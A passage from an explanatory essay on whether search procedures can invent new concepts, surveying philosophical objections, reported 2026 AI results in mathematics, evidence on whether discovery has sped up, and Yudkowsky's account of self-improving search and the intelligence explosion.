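2. A program can only work out the consequences of the categories and rules it starts with.
3. A program therefore cannot find a use that was not already implicit in those categories and rules.
4. Organisms find such uses, from mathematicians down to bacteria.
5. Organisms therefore do things that no program can do, and AI made of programs cannot reach general intelligence.

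They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, all determined by the studs. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that nobody could have listed.

A searcher does not need a list of every use of an engine block, which does seem impossible to write, if it has a description from which the uses follow. A program with no entry for "nutcracker" could represent the block by its shape, weight and hardness, simulate dropping coconuts on it, and find that they break. Likewise, a program that represents bricks only by how their studs connect could not handle the tape and knife, but one that represents them as pieces of plastic could. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could deduce the coconut use from suitable properties and rules, but they reply that this would not count as discovering a new use, which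 makes step 3 true by definition. A person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on properties the block already had, so it is hard to see why the discovery would be new for the person but not for the program.

They also imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only the engine block. By moving at random, it might hit the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But nothing would indicate that this matters more than having pushed the block to the left. If opening a coconut takes several such steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one. They conclude that the robot depends on blind luck "over some unknown time scale". This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns how long the search would take, and the robot could still eventually succeed.

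Another part of the argument is that programs cannot want anything. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that living things can set their own goals because they make and maintain themselves. Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, not on a history of internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that a trained language model has such a history, stored in the gigabytes of numbers that its training produced.

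Even if organisms are special in this way, a program that searches for better AI does not have to want better AI, because people can give it that goal. Roli and colleagues call "quite serious" the objection that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation by observing behaviour. In that case, they write, their argument may have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about living things than the alternative. That may be true, but an imitation that invented as well as a person would be enough for the intelligence explosion argument.

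### Concepts that are neither true nor false

Designers often begin with a description of something that nobody knows how to make. The French design theorist Armand Hatchuel thought Simon's account of problem solving left this out, and in *Towards Design Theory and Expandable Rationality* (2001) he called it Simon's "unfinished program". *A New Approach of Innovative Design* (Hatchuel and Weil, 2003) introduced C-K theory, named after concepts and knowledge, as a precise definition of design that separates it from problem solving.

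In C-K theory, a designer's knowledge consists of propositions the designer can call true or false, and a concept is a proposition the designer cannot yet call either. In 1799, "a machine that flies on fixed wings" was a concept, since nothing then known showed whether it was possible. The designer makes the concept more specific, perhaps by adding propellers. That raises new questions, such as how much thrust a propeller gives, and the answers suggest further additions. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *C-K Theory* describes this as a double expansion, of the unknown and of the known. The concept becomes knowledge when someone builds such a machine and it flies.

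Hatchuel objects to Simon's theory on the grounds that design is more than problem solving. He assumes that problem solving takes place in a fixed problem space, and argues that designers add properties that were not part of the original idea and acquire knowledge that changes what the idea means. *C-K Design Theory* (Hatchuel, Le Masson and Weil, 2019) describes Simon's theory as based on search algorithms in complex combinatorial problem spaces. In *Theories of design*, the blogger jmkorhonen says that critics have caricatured Simon, who did not assume fixed goals in the later editions of his book.

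Whoever is right about Simon, the objection is stronger against programs with a fixed list of candidates than against search in general. The C-K designer proposes a property, looks for knowledge that supports it or rules it out, and uses the answer to decide what to propose next. This is a search whose space grows as it proceeds. People also find it hard to leave the space they start in. Hatchuel and colleagues discuss "fixation", designers' tendency to explore only a limited set of the alternatives they could imagine.

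### No method for new explanations

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that there is no logical method for having new ideas. A theory covers cases that nobody has observed, so no set of observations can imply it. Scientists have to guess, and logic helps them only when they test the guess.

The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks that good explanations, meaning accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does, are hard to vary. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the sadness of the goddess Demeter, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the earth's axis also explains the seasons, and nobody can change the details of that account without spoiling it. BACON rediscovered Kepler's law, which is a regularity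 and not an explanation, but it had no means of proposing that something pulls the planets towards the sun.

Observations do not imply explanations, but that does not rule out a method for finding explanations, because a method does not have to derive its results from what people already know. A search proposes candidates that may be wrong and discards the ones that fail, which is very close to how Popper described science. He also compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection. His argument rules out a recipe that guarantees new theories, but not heuristics, which come with no such guarantee.

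Deutsch thinks machines could create explanations. He argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain, so a program that creates explanations must be possible. But he says nobody knows how to write one, because nobody understands how people come up with guesses worth testing. The same difficulty arose with the Wrights' choice of bicycles over cars.

### Searching over rules

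In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, the computer scientist Wiggins (2006) tried to make Boden's ideas precise enough to describe programs. The framework begins with a universe, U, of every possible concept, including incomplete ones. A set of rules, R, determines which of these belong to the conceptual space, C. A second set, T, is the creator's technique for getting from one concept to the next. A third, E, determines how much each concept is worth. Exploratory creativity means using T to look for concepts in C that score well under E.

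Boden's transformational creativity changes R, and so changes C. People can write rules down, and a program can generate and compare sets of them, so Wiggins describes a meta-level search in which the candidates are sets of rules. A new R and T do well if they give access to new concepts that score well under E. On this account, transformational creativity is exploratory creativity at the meta level. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a later version in which the measure of value can also change, although the meta-level search then needs its own measure of value.

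Wiggins's example, which Boden often used, is August Kekulé's discovery of the structure of benzene in the 1860s. Chemists had thought of carbon atoms as joining in chains, and Kekulé allowed them to form rings. This changed R but not E, because chemists still judged a structure by whether it explained the chemical data. So some of the greatest inventions change the space without changing the measure of success.

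The starting point of non-Euclidean geometry looks almost easy to find by search. Euclid had only five postulates, so a program that tried denying each of them would soon come to the fifth. It would then have to work out the consequences and find some reason to value them. Saccheri worked out consequences but found no reason to value them, and for nearly a century after him, mathematicians would still have given the new geometry a low score.

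If a creator's technique cannot reach anything valuable, Wiggins suggests using a valuable concept as a guide to a better technique. But he finds "no clear way" to choose the guiding concept automatically, except at random or by consulting an oracle, such as a human user. He also thinks a creator must in some sense be aware of its own rules before it can search for alternatives.

The boundary between exploring and transforming is also less firm than it looks. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) argues that one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only after fixing a starting point. A student who learns on the first day that postulates are optional can find Lobachevsky's geometry by exploring. In *Search and notions of creativity*, the computer scientist Colin Johnson gives the example of a program that searches for melodies. Its designer might define a melody as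 a sequence of notes in one key, then notice that some melodies change key halfway through, and enlarge the space to include them. Johnson adds that every human creation lies within the space of physically possible actions, so any transformation is exploration of that larger space, although he doubts whether anyone can imagine actually searching it.

A program can carry out a modest version of the meta-level search. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, wrote procedures that make a language model combine, explore or transform. In the transformational procedure, the model proposes changes to a problem's assumptions while keeping its essential requirements, then looks for solutions under the new assumptions. They tested the procedures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on designing traffic control for a one-lane bridge and an electricity tariff that would lower peak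 demand. Over ten attempts per method, the transformational procedure scored highest on both tasks for the average of novelty and usefulness. On 100 tasks that asked a smaller model for scientific hypotheses, the exploratory procedure did best, winning 32.7% of its comparisons against 25.5% for the next-best method.

Changing the assumptions can help a program, at least on small problems where it is fairly clear what a good answer would be. But this evidence comes from only two design tasks, and the rules for a bridge are very different from the axioms of geometry. When the transformational procedure failed on the hypotheses, the model had sometimes found a meaningful change of assumption but not carried its consequences through to the final answer.

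### Everything that anyone can write down

A search over rules needs its own rules, and those might also exclude the desired concept. Adding a third level would only postpone the problem. Searching in a language that can express any description, such as English or a general-purpose programming language, avoids the problem.

Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, each with 40 lines of 80 characters. With 29 characters, there are 29^1,312,000 such books, a number with nearly two million digits. One of them explains non-Euclidean geometry, and another explains the most important scientific concept of the year 2300, if it can be explained in 410 pages of English.

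People regularly learn new concepts from textbooks, so a suitable string of letters is enough to give a concept to a reader who lacks it. This library can therefore supply new concepts even if a concept is more than a string of letters. This argument covers mathematical theories, computer programs and most designs for AI systems, which people already pass on in writing, but not some skills that may be impossible to put into words.

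There is little dispute left, then, that search can reach a new concept if someone can describe it. What matters is how long the search takes. Klainerman makes the same point about mathematical proofs. Within a fixed formal system, a program that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists, but this is usually "hopelessly slow". Suppose that the definition of a group, for example, takes 100 symbols from an alphabet of 20. There are about 10^130 strings of that length. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35 of them.

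Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, measure the difficulty of a search by density, the number of good candidates divided by the number of all candidates. Of the 17,576 three-letter strings, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, so a random string has a 7.6% chance of being a word, and thirty tries give about a 91% chance of finding at least one. In Borges's library, they estimate the density of books made up entirely of English words, in any order, at about 10^−655,980. They conclude that creativity cannot be a direct search for finished artefacts.

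Density measures how well a searcher would do by picking at random, but useful search is not random. (The no-free-lunch theorems raise a related problem about performance averaged over all possible tasks.) What a searcher has learned can enormously raise the density among the candidates it tries. A language model rarely writes a page of anything but English words, so it avoids nearly all the books that Ventura and Brown were counting. They accept this, but call language models a creative dead end because training makes them imitate what people have already written. The proofs AI produced in 2026 have made that verdict hard to defend, at least as a claim about everything that can be built from such models.

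A searcher also has to recognise a good concept when it finds one. For every book in the library that correctly explains gravity, vast numbers of equally fluent books explain it wrongly. A reader could tell them apart only by checking them against observations, such as measurements of Mercury's orbit or photographs of the stars during an eclipse, like the ones astronomers took in 1919 to test Einstein's theory.

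### Searching for short programs

Ventura and Brown propose searching for short programs that produce good artefacts, instead of searching for the artefacts themselves. For example, the first million decimal digits of pi are one of 10^1,000,000 possible strings of that length. But a program of about 200 characters can calculate them, and if each character is one of 100, there are only 10^400 programs of that length. That is still far too many to try one by one, but it is fewer by a factor of 10^999,600.

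The same idea explains why changing a rule can have such large effects. The theorems of non-Euclidean geometry would fill many books, but the postulates that generate them fit on a page and differ from Euclid's by about a sentence. Bolyai and Lobachevsky had to change only one postulate, whereas someone searching through possible theorems would have had to change thousands of them consistently.

A program that prints a million zeros is short but uninteresting, so Ventura and Brown add a condition on running time. An object is trivial if a short, fast program produces it, and random, like a list of coin tosses, if only a long program does. An object is valuable if it has a short program that must run for a long time, because discovering it takes real work.

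Good candidates therefore take a lot of computation to test. If the valuable programs are slow, the searcher has to run many slow programs to find them, and most will be worthless. The searcher also can't be certain how short a program an object needs, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, called the Kolmogorov complexity, for every object. Ventura and Brown have made the search space smaller, but they have not supplied the judgement that Saccheri lacked. They need one evaluator for the artefacts and another for the programs that search for them, and they admit that finding the second "may prove challenging".

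The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary available. Before Galois, using the symmetry group of an equation would have meant building the idea up from permutations of the equation's solutions. Mathematicians can now refer to it in a few words, which also shortens the descriptions of concepts that build on it. A program could similarly name its useful results and use those names in later candidates. It would still be searching the same space of programs, but it could find concepts whose descriptions had previously been too long. Johnson suggests that building up a vocabulary within a large space may be more transformational than making a minor change to the rules of a trivial one.

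### People as an existence proof

Advocates of the search account can also point out that people invent new concepts. If minds are physical processes, and a computer can simulate any physical process closely enough, then some program can invent new concepts too. This argument doesn't depend on anyone understanding how people do it.

Klainerman disputes the claim that minds are only physical. He believes that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality. His clearest example is mathematics, since nobody can see or touch a number, yet wishing can't change its properties. He compares the brain to a radio, which stops playing if someone damages its circuits, although the music comes from elsewhere.

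Even if numbers are not physical, it does not follow that finding out about them takes a non-physical mind, since a pocket calculator gives correct answers about them. The comparison with the radio shows that a damaged brain could impair a mind located somewhere else, but it gives no reason to think that the mind is located there. It also fits the effects of brain damage rather badly, because an injury to the brain can change a person's judgement and character, while a broken radio may crackle or fall silent but does not change the speaker's opinions.

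Roli and colleagues reject the existence proof in a different way. They accept that organisms are entirely natural but deny that a program can reproduce everything organisms do. To defend this, they would need to identify something in an organism that a computer cannot simulate, or explain why a sufficiently accurate simulation would still fail to invent. They point to the way organisms maintain themselves, but acknowledge that other researchers have simulated a diagram of this kind of organisation on a computer. They claim that no such model will ever capture all of an organism's behaviour, and support this with the earlier argument about uses that nobody can list.

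If minds are physical, then some program can produce new concepts. But this does not show that the program would work by search. Johnson assumes that search can reproduce the relevant aspects of mind, whatever happens in a brain. The time and energy the program would need are also uncertain. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, so a system that already knows how to invent can do so with little power. But evolution took billions of years to produce that brain, and mathematicians then took more than two thousand years to get from Euclid's fifth postulate to Lobachevsky's.

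### Impossible, or too expensive

The critics could be claiming that no search can find new concepts, or only that no known search can feasibly find them. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, draws a similar distinction in his reply to a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human mind and brain. He answers that they have shown this to be impossible in practice, with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible.

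The arguments that finding new concepts by search is strictly impossible are weak. Roli and colleagues reach that conclusion by not counting anything a program deduces as new. Klainerman could argue for it from his view of the mind, but in his questions about loss functions, which do not depend on that view, he asks only for an account that nobody has yet given. Hatchuel's objection applies to fixed spaces, but a search over rules or programs can change its space as it goes. Popper rules out a logical method for having ideas, but not guessing and testing, and Deutsch expects a creative program to be possible.

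The same arguments are much stronger as claims about how much time and computation a search would take. A searcher without good guidance faces spaces like the 10^130 possible definitions of a group, with no gradient to follow. It may be unable to recognize a good concept when it finds one, because the benefits may take decades to appear. To recognize good concepts, Wiggins needs an oracle, and Ventura and Brown need an evaluator they do not have. This objection matters most for forecasting an intelligence explosion, since a search that would outlast the universe cannot improve anything. Johnson quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that an "impossibility in fact" can be more interesting than a possibility in principle.

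The large amount of computation needed to find new concepts by search can fall, so it is a weaker objection than strict impossibility. It depends on how well programs guess and how well they judge the results, and both have improved quickly. A single good example would also count heavily against the critics, such as a program that started with only the mathematics of 1800, dropped Euclid's fifth postulate, and gave good reasons for keeping what it found.

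## What AI systems have invented and discovered so far

Companies trained the AI systems of 2026 on much of what mathematicians have written, so none of the systems' results tests the critics' claims as cleanly as rediscovering non-Euclidean geometry from only the mathematics known in 1800 would. But these systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and specialists have begun to work out where the ideas came from.

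Most of the cases are in mathematics, which has an unusually good evaluator. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what they think it means, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wondered whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can form a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven problems for which it offered a million dollars each, and set out exactly what would count as an answer either way.

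OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had shown that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the others, gave them the Euler result, and used another AI tool to collect the best insights from each group for further prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. Their singularity is a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

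The agents proposed and tested ideas, but people chose the problem and decided where to concentrate the effort. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade that has a singularity. Each solution needs a smooth outside force, but the combined force could be rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents seem to have contributed a cascade that keeps the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

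Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had taken up the same strategy about a year earlier. Scientific American reports that they made slow progress with language models until August, when they proved their own result about the Euler equations. The strategy was available to everyone, but carrying it out took stronger models, or many more of them. This is close to what would happen if premise 2 were false and people had to supply the concepts.

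### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. These points determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. The hypothesis is that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part greater than some fixed number below 1.

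OpenAI published a proof of the weaker statement in October, with the line at 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected such a proof to need them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the computer scientist Ying Xie describes the main device as a chain of transformations that turns sums nobody could control into a family of sums for which mathematicians already had good estimates.

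In August, Anthropic described in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) how a staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but after trying 650 ideas that didn't work, it raised the proportion of zeros proven to be on the critical line from about 42% to 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Axios for *AI is changing math* (2026) that Claude was doing interesting research, not only solving the problems people gave it. But the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, because even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would allow a tiny fraction to be elsewhere.

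On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof seems to have taken a different route from the August approaches, so Maynard may well have been right about them. The percentage of zeros was an easy score to raise but a poor guide to a proof, which is the trap Kenneth Stanley warns about.

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and he chose the general plan. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. He counted points by building a function that equals zero many times over at each of them. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then produced dozens of steps that astonished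 him. In one, it replaced Stepanov's repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum with a million terms, the chain has about a thousand links.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed it the next day. Other mathematicians ran it independently, using several checking programs in case one had a fault. It is harder to tell whether the proof contains a new concept, because hardly anyone understands it yet. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that mathematicians want insight from a proof as well as certainty, and that this one provides no insight. That is a fair complaint about what people have gained so far, but Claude may have found a useful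 concept that nobody has yet picked out of those 17 million lines. Some of the length was certainly unnecessary, since a version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Waves and networks

A wave that starts spread around a sphere can focus near the centre and briefly become much larger. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, specifies how much milder this effect is when averaged over time than at its worst moment. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the conjecture on 18 October and formalized the proof in Lean the next day.

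*OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the method. Wang is a specialist whose own work had improved earlier results on the problem. Many of those results used induction on scales, which splits the wave into pieces and passes estimates from one size of piece to the next through a series of inequalities. Each inequality can lose information about how the pieces cancel. For example, if two waves have heights of 3 and −2 at some point, their sum is 1, and the square of that sum is 1. Squaring the heights separately and adding the results gives 13, which no longer shows that the waves nearly cancelled.

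OpenAI's models built a quantity from the square of the sum, which preserves the cancellation, and used the conservation law that this quantity obeys. To get a bound on the wave, they then solved a Monge–Ampère equation, a type more familiar from geometry and from problems about transporting material efficiently. Wang finds a precedent in a theorem by Denis Serre, whose proof has the same three main ingredients. But the new proof's conservation law involves additional variables, and the proof needed an extra correction because one of its terms could be positive or negative.

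This is the best candidate so far for a new method. Wang calls it the "coherent energy" method and wrote the exposition for experts in the field who may never have seen the equations it uses. Johnson-Laird complained in 2005 that programs did not use analogies as the Wright brothers had. Applying Serre's kind of argument to waves looks at least as useful as the Wrights' treatment of a propeller as a wing, however the models arrived at it.

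In November AI also supplied the main ideas for an algorithm. Suppose a company wants to connect some towns by cable, and knows the cost of a cable between each pair. The cheapest set of cables that connects them all is a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that finds it in time at worst proportional to the number of possible cables. In 1995 they found one that relies on random choices, but nobody found one that doesn't until Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did so recently. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Their statement is more persuasive than a company's announcement, because they gave up credit they could have claimed.

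The algorithm will probably not save anyone much time, because Bernard Chazelle's method from 2000 is slower by a factor of less than five for any network that could physically exist. As with the proofs, experts had set this goal long before.

### How new are the ideas?

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Xie examined 38 of these groups, chosen for how well known their problems are. For each group, an AI system usually picked up to three devices from the proof, traced what they did, searched for earlier versions, and graded each device as new, a new combination, a small refinement or unclear.

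Xie classed some devices as new, including a special kind of code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. But Xie puts most emphasis on established methods used in new settings, such as a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points that helped settle an old question about infinite groups. Xie also found rediscoveries that did not cite the original work, but no new foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, a framework from 2012 that reorganised parts of number theory and geometry.

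This fits Franceschelli and Musolesi's view that AI agents combine and explore but do not transform. But it supports that view less than it seems to, because nobody has graded a comparable set of human proofs this way, and very few of those would contain anything like perfectoid spaces. A proof of a famous conjecture is also an odd place to look for a theory whose value takes decades to appear. If one of these manuscripts had contained Galois's theory, a reader looking for up to three devices that made the proof work might have listed it only as a lemma.

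Reuse is also evidence that a concept is valuable. Xie took a lemma from one of OpenAI's proofs about electronic circuits and used it to extend the result from three-layer circuits to circuits with any fixed number of layers. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes another case, in which Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, got a proof from ChatGPT that used a method no person had thought of. Experts believe the method may have further uses.

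### Research without a famous problem

A research organisation mostly works on questions that nobody has written down as conjectures. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, took tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

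In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. These are failures of search, because the models considered too few candidates and evaluated them badly.

GPT-6.2 Astra also supplied the ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, which was announced within a week of Epoch's results. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch graded every task it set. Khanna and his colleagues published a success, and failed attempts at other problems could have gone unreported. OpenAI's September effort shows how much unreported failures could matter, because it covered all six open Clay problems and solved one. Epoch's result comes from one organisation's tasks, but it is the better guide to how models do on ordinary research.

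Tests of creativity also give mixed results. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) asked 35 models to connect unrelated things. Some tasks required a chain of associations or an analogy, and others required a blend, a new concept with properties of its own, such as a "market colony" made from Adam Smith and bacteria. The models did 10 to 16 percentage points worse on blends, because they struggled to find an abstraction that covered both things. Yet 75 people who took the same tests scored below nearly every model.

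The models' inventions also overlapped. About one in five of the concepts they invented for a given item reused properties from another model's invention. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, asked 40 times for ten nouns as different as possible, included "quasar" in 39 of its lists. Such repetition would seriously weaken a large search, since 10,000 agents with the same idea produce only one candidate. OpenAI's staff had to encourage their groups of agents to try different approaches.

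### Has discovery sped up?

If AI has become good at discovery in general, the total number of discoveries should be rising faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this in public records. Its August 2026 note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, concluded that discovery had accelerated sharply for software security flaws and somewhat in mathematics, with no clear change in optimisation (finding faster or more efficient algorithms). The table gives some of the note's data series.

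| Series | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June 2026 |
| Flaws in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August 2026 |
| Flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August 2026 |
| New papers in combinatorics | 377 in January 2026 | 743 in July 2026 |
| Yearly speed gain of Gurobi, a program for planning problems | 13.1% in 2024 | 0.6% in 2025 |
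| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points gained a year since 2013 | no sign of acceleration |
| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | 2.3755 in 1990 | 2.371339 in 2024 |

Counts of security flaws and papers can rise much faster than more meaningful measures. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited rose by only 10%. In June, Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Output per author had risen, but mostly because papers had more authors.

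The series closest to software-only improvement is nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Training has become about 700 times more efficient since 2019. AI produced five of the improvements, which account for a small share of the total. METR found this puzzling because AI companies had announced many optimisations of their own. It suggested that companies might be keeping their best ones secret, or that people had spent far more looking for security flaws.

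The optimisation series are evidence against the popular explanation that AI succeeds wherever a machine can check the answer. A computer can time a training run or play 20,000 games of chess, so a machine can easily check proposed improvements here too. Easy checking may be necessary for rapid discovery, but it is evidently not sufficient. Perhaps people have already found most of the easy improvements to Stockfish, while old software still has many undiscovered flaws.

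The mathematical part of the note, which listed Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, has gone out of date since August. In October OpenAI's release also included a proof, with a Lean version, that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 2.25. This lowered the bound by 0.121, about fifty times as much as the previous six improvements combined. But as Xie explains, the proof shows that faster methods exist without giving one, so nobody can yet use it to multiply matrices faster.

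### Physics from before 1911

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. The test would partly answer Klainerman's question about the theory.

Many of the ingredients of general relativity were in print by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had realised that people in free fall do not feel their own weight. Astronomers had measured the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and by 1901 two Italian mathematicians had turned it into a practical method of calculation. Einstein learned about this geometry from a friend, Marcel Grossmann, in 1912. A specialist could therefore describe general relativity, too, as a surprising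 synthesis of well-known ideas. Yet it changed what physicists meant by gravity, whereas the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis left the concept of a prime number as it was. This suggests that a result can contain a new concept even if all its ingredients are old.

A weakness of the test is that the judges know the answer. If a model produced a hundred theories of gravity, the judges would recognise Einstein's, which nobody in 1911 could have done. A fairer version would make the model choose one theory and defend it, perhaps by calculating Mercury's orbit. The experimenters would also have to keep out later knowledge, which could enter through a misdated book, a modern preface or a hint in the question.

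Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained a family of small models, Ranke-4B, only on old texts, to study how people of the time saw the world rather than to look for new physics. The earliest model has a cut-off of 1913. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), fewer than the roughly 130 billion that OpenAI's agents wrote while solving Navier–Stokes. If a model this small failed to find general relativity, we would learn very little about whether a larger one could.

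### When no machine can check the answer

If a model's proposals are right once in a thousand times, the chance that at least one of 10,000 proposals is right is over 99.99%, and a perfect checker such as Lean will pick out the right ones. If the checker is instead a person who accepts every right proposal but also 5% of the wrong ones, they will accept about 10 right proposals and 500 wrong ones, so only 2% of the accepted proposals will be right. Making a million proposals leaves that figure at 2%. More computing power therefore makes up for poor guesses when the checker is perfect, but mostly adds wrong proposals that pass the check when the checker is fallible.

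A mechanical checker also helps during training, when companies use it to reward models for correct answers. METR mentions this kind of training as one possible reason why models that contributed almost nothing new in early 2025 were making discoveries a year later. Nobody can train a model this way to judge which questions are worth asking, because no program can score that judgment.

For these reasons, success in mathematics is only weak evidence that models will succeed in fields such as history, medicine or the choice of research projects. It is still some evidence, because the methods that Wang and Dunn describe would have been impressive without Lean, and a model that can connect distant parts of mathematics may be able to do the same elsewhere. But in mathematics the model could be wrong 650 times with little consequence. A medical researcher who needs a clinical trial for each idea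 could not test 650 wrong ones, and models that prefer their own work to better work by people are not yet reliable enough to choose which ideas to test.

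## Whether a search procedure can improve itself

Premise 3 requires inventions that improve the inventor, such as a search method that finds better search methods. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because it would not make the program that found it better at finding proofs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that inventions that improve the inventor have been extremely rare, and that progress would look very different if they became common.

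### The protected level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space. A mind plans by searching possible futures and invents by searching possible designs. Throwing car parts together at random would almost never produce anything that rolled. Natural selection also hits small targets, such as cats, without a mind.

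In evolution, organisms such as cats and butterflies belong to the object level, and mutation, sexual recombination and selection belong to the meta level. Over billions of years, the object level became enormously complicated while the meta level hardly changed. A few times, organisms evolved something that altered evolution itself, such as sex, which let genes from different ancestors combine. Biologists organise the history of life around these events.

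Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in human history. Writing and the experimental method help people think, but they rely on a human brain, whose parts haven't changed since the first farmers. A chimpanzee told to test its ideas by experiment would gain nothing. He calls the part that does the thinking and stays the same "protected". He compares the history of life and technology to a search that leaps from island to island. Good islands tend to be near better ones, but "the jumper doesn't change its legs", meaning that the search procedure stays the same.

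An AI that could rewrite its own search methods would have no protected level of this kind. The laws of physics would stay fixed, but they are not part of the search procedure. If the AI was too weak to improve itself much, little would change. If each rewrite made it better at making the next one, its progress over time would be unlike anything in the past.

This is a good reason not to treat the lack of an intelligence explosion so far as strong evidence against one. We can infer much less from it about how far the rewriting would go. A few changes to natural selection had huge effects partly because, as Yudkowsky points out, it began by accident and was very inefficient. A search method that skilled engineers have already worked on may have less room for improvement.

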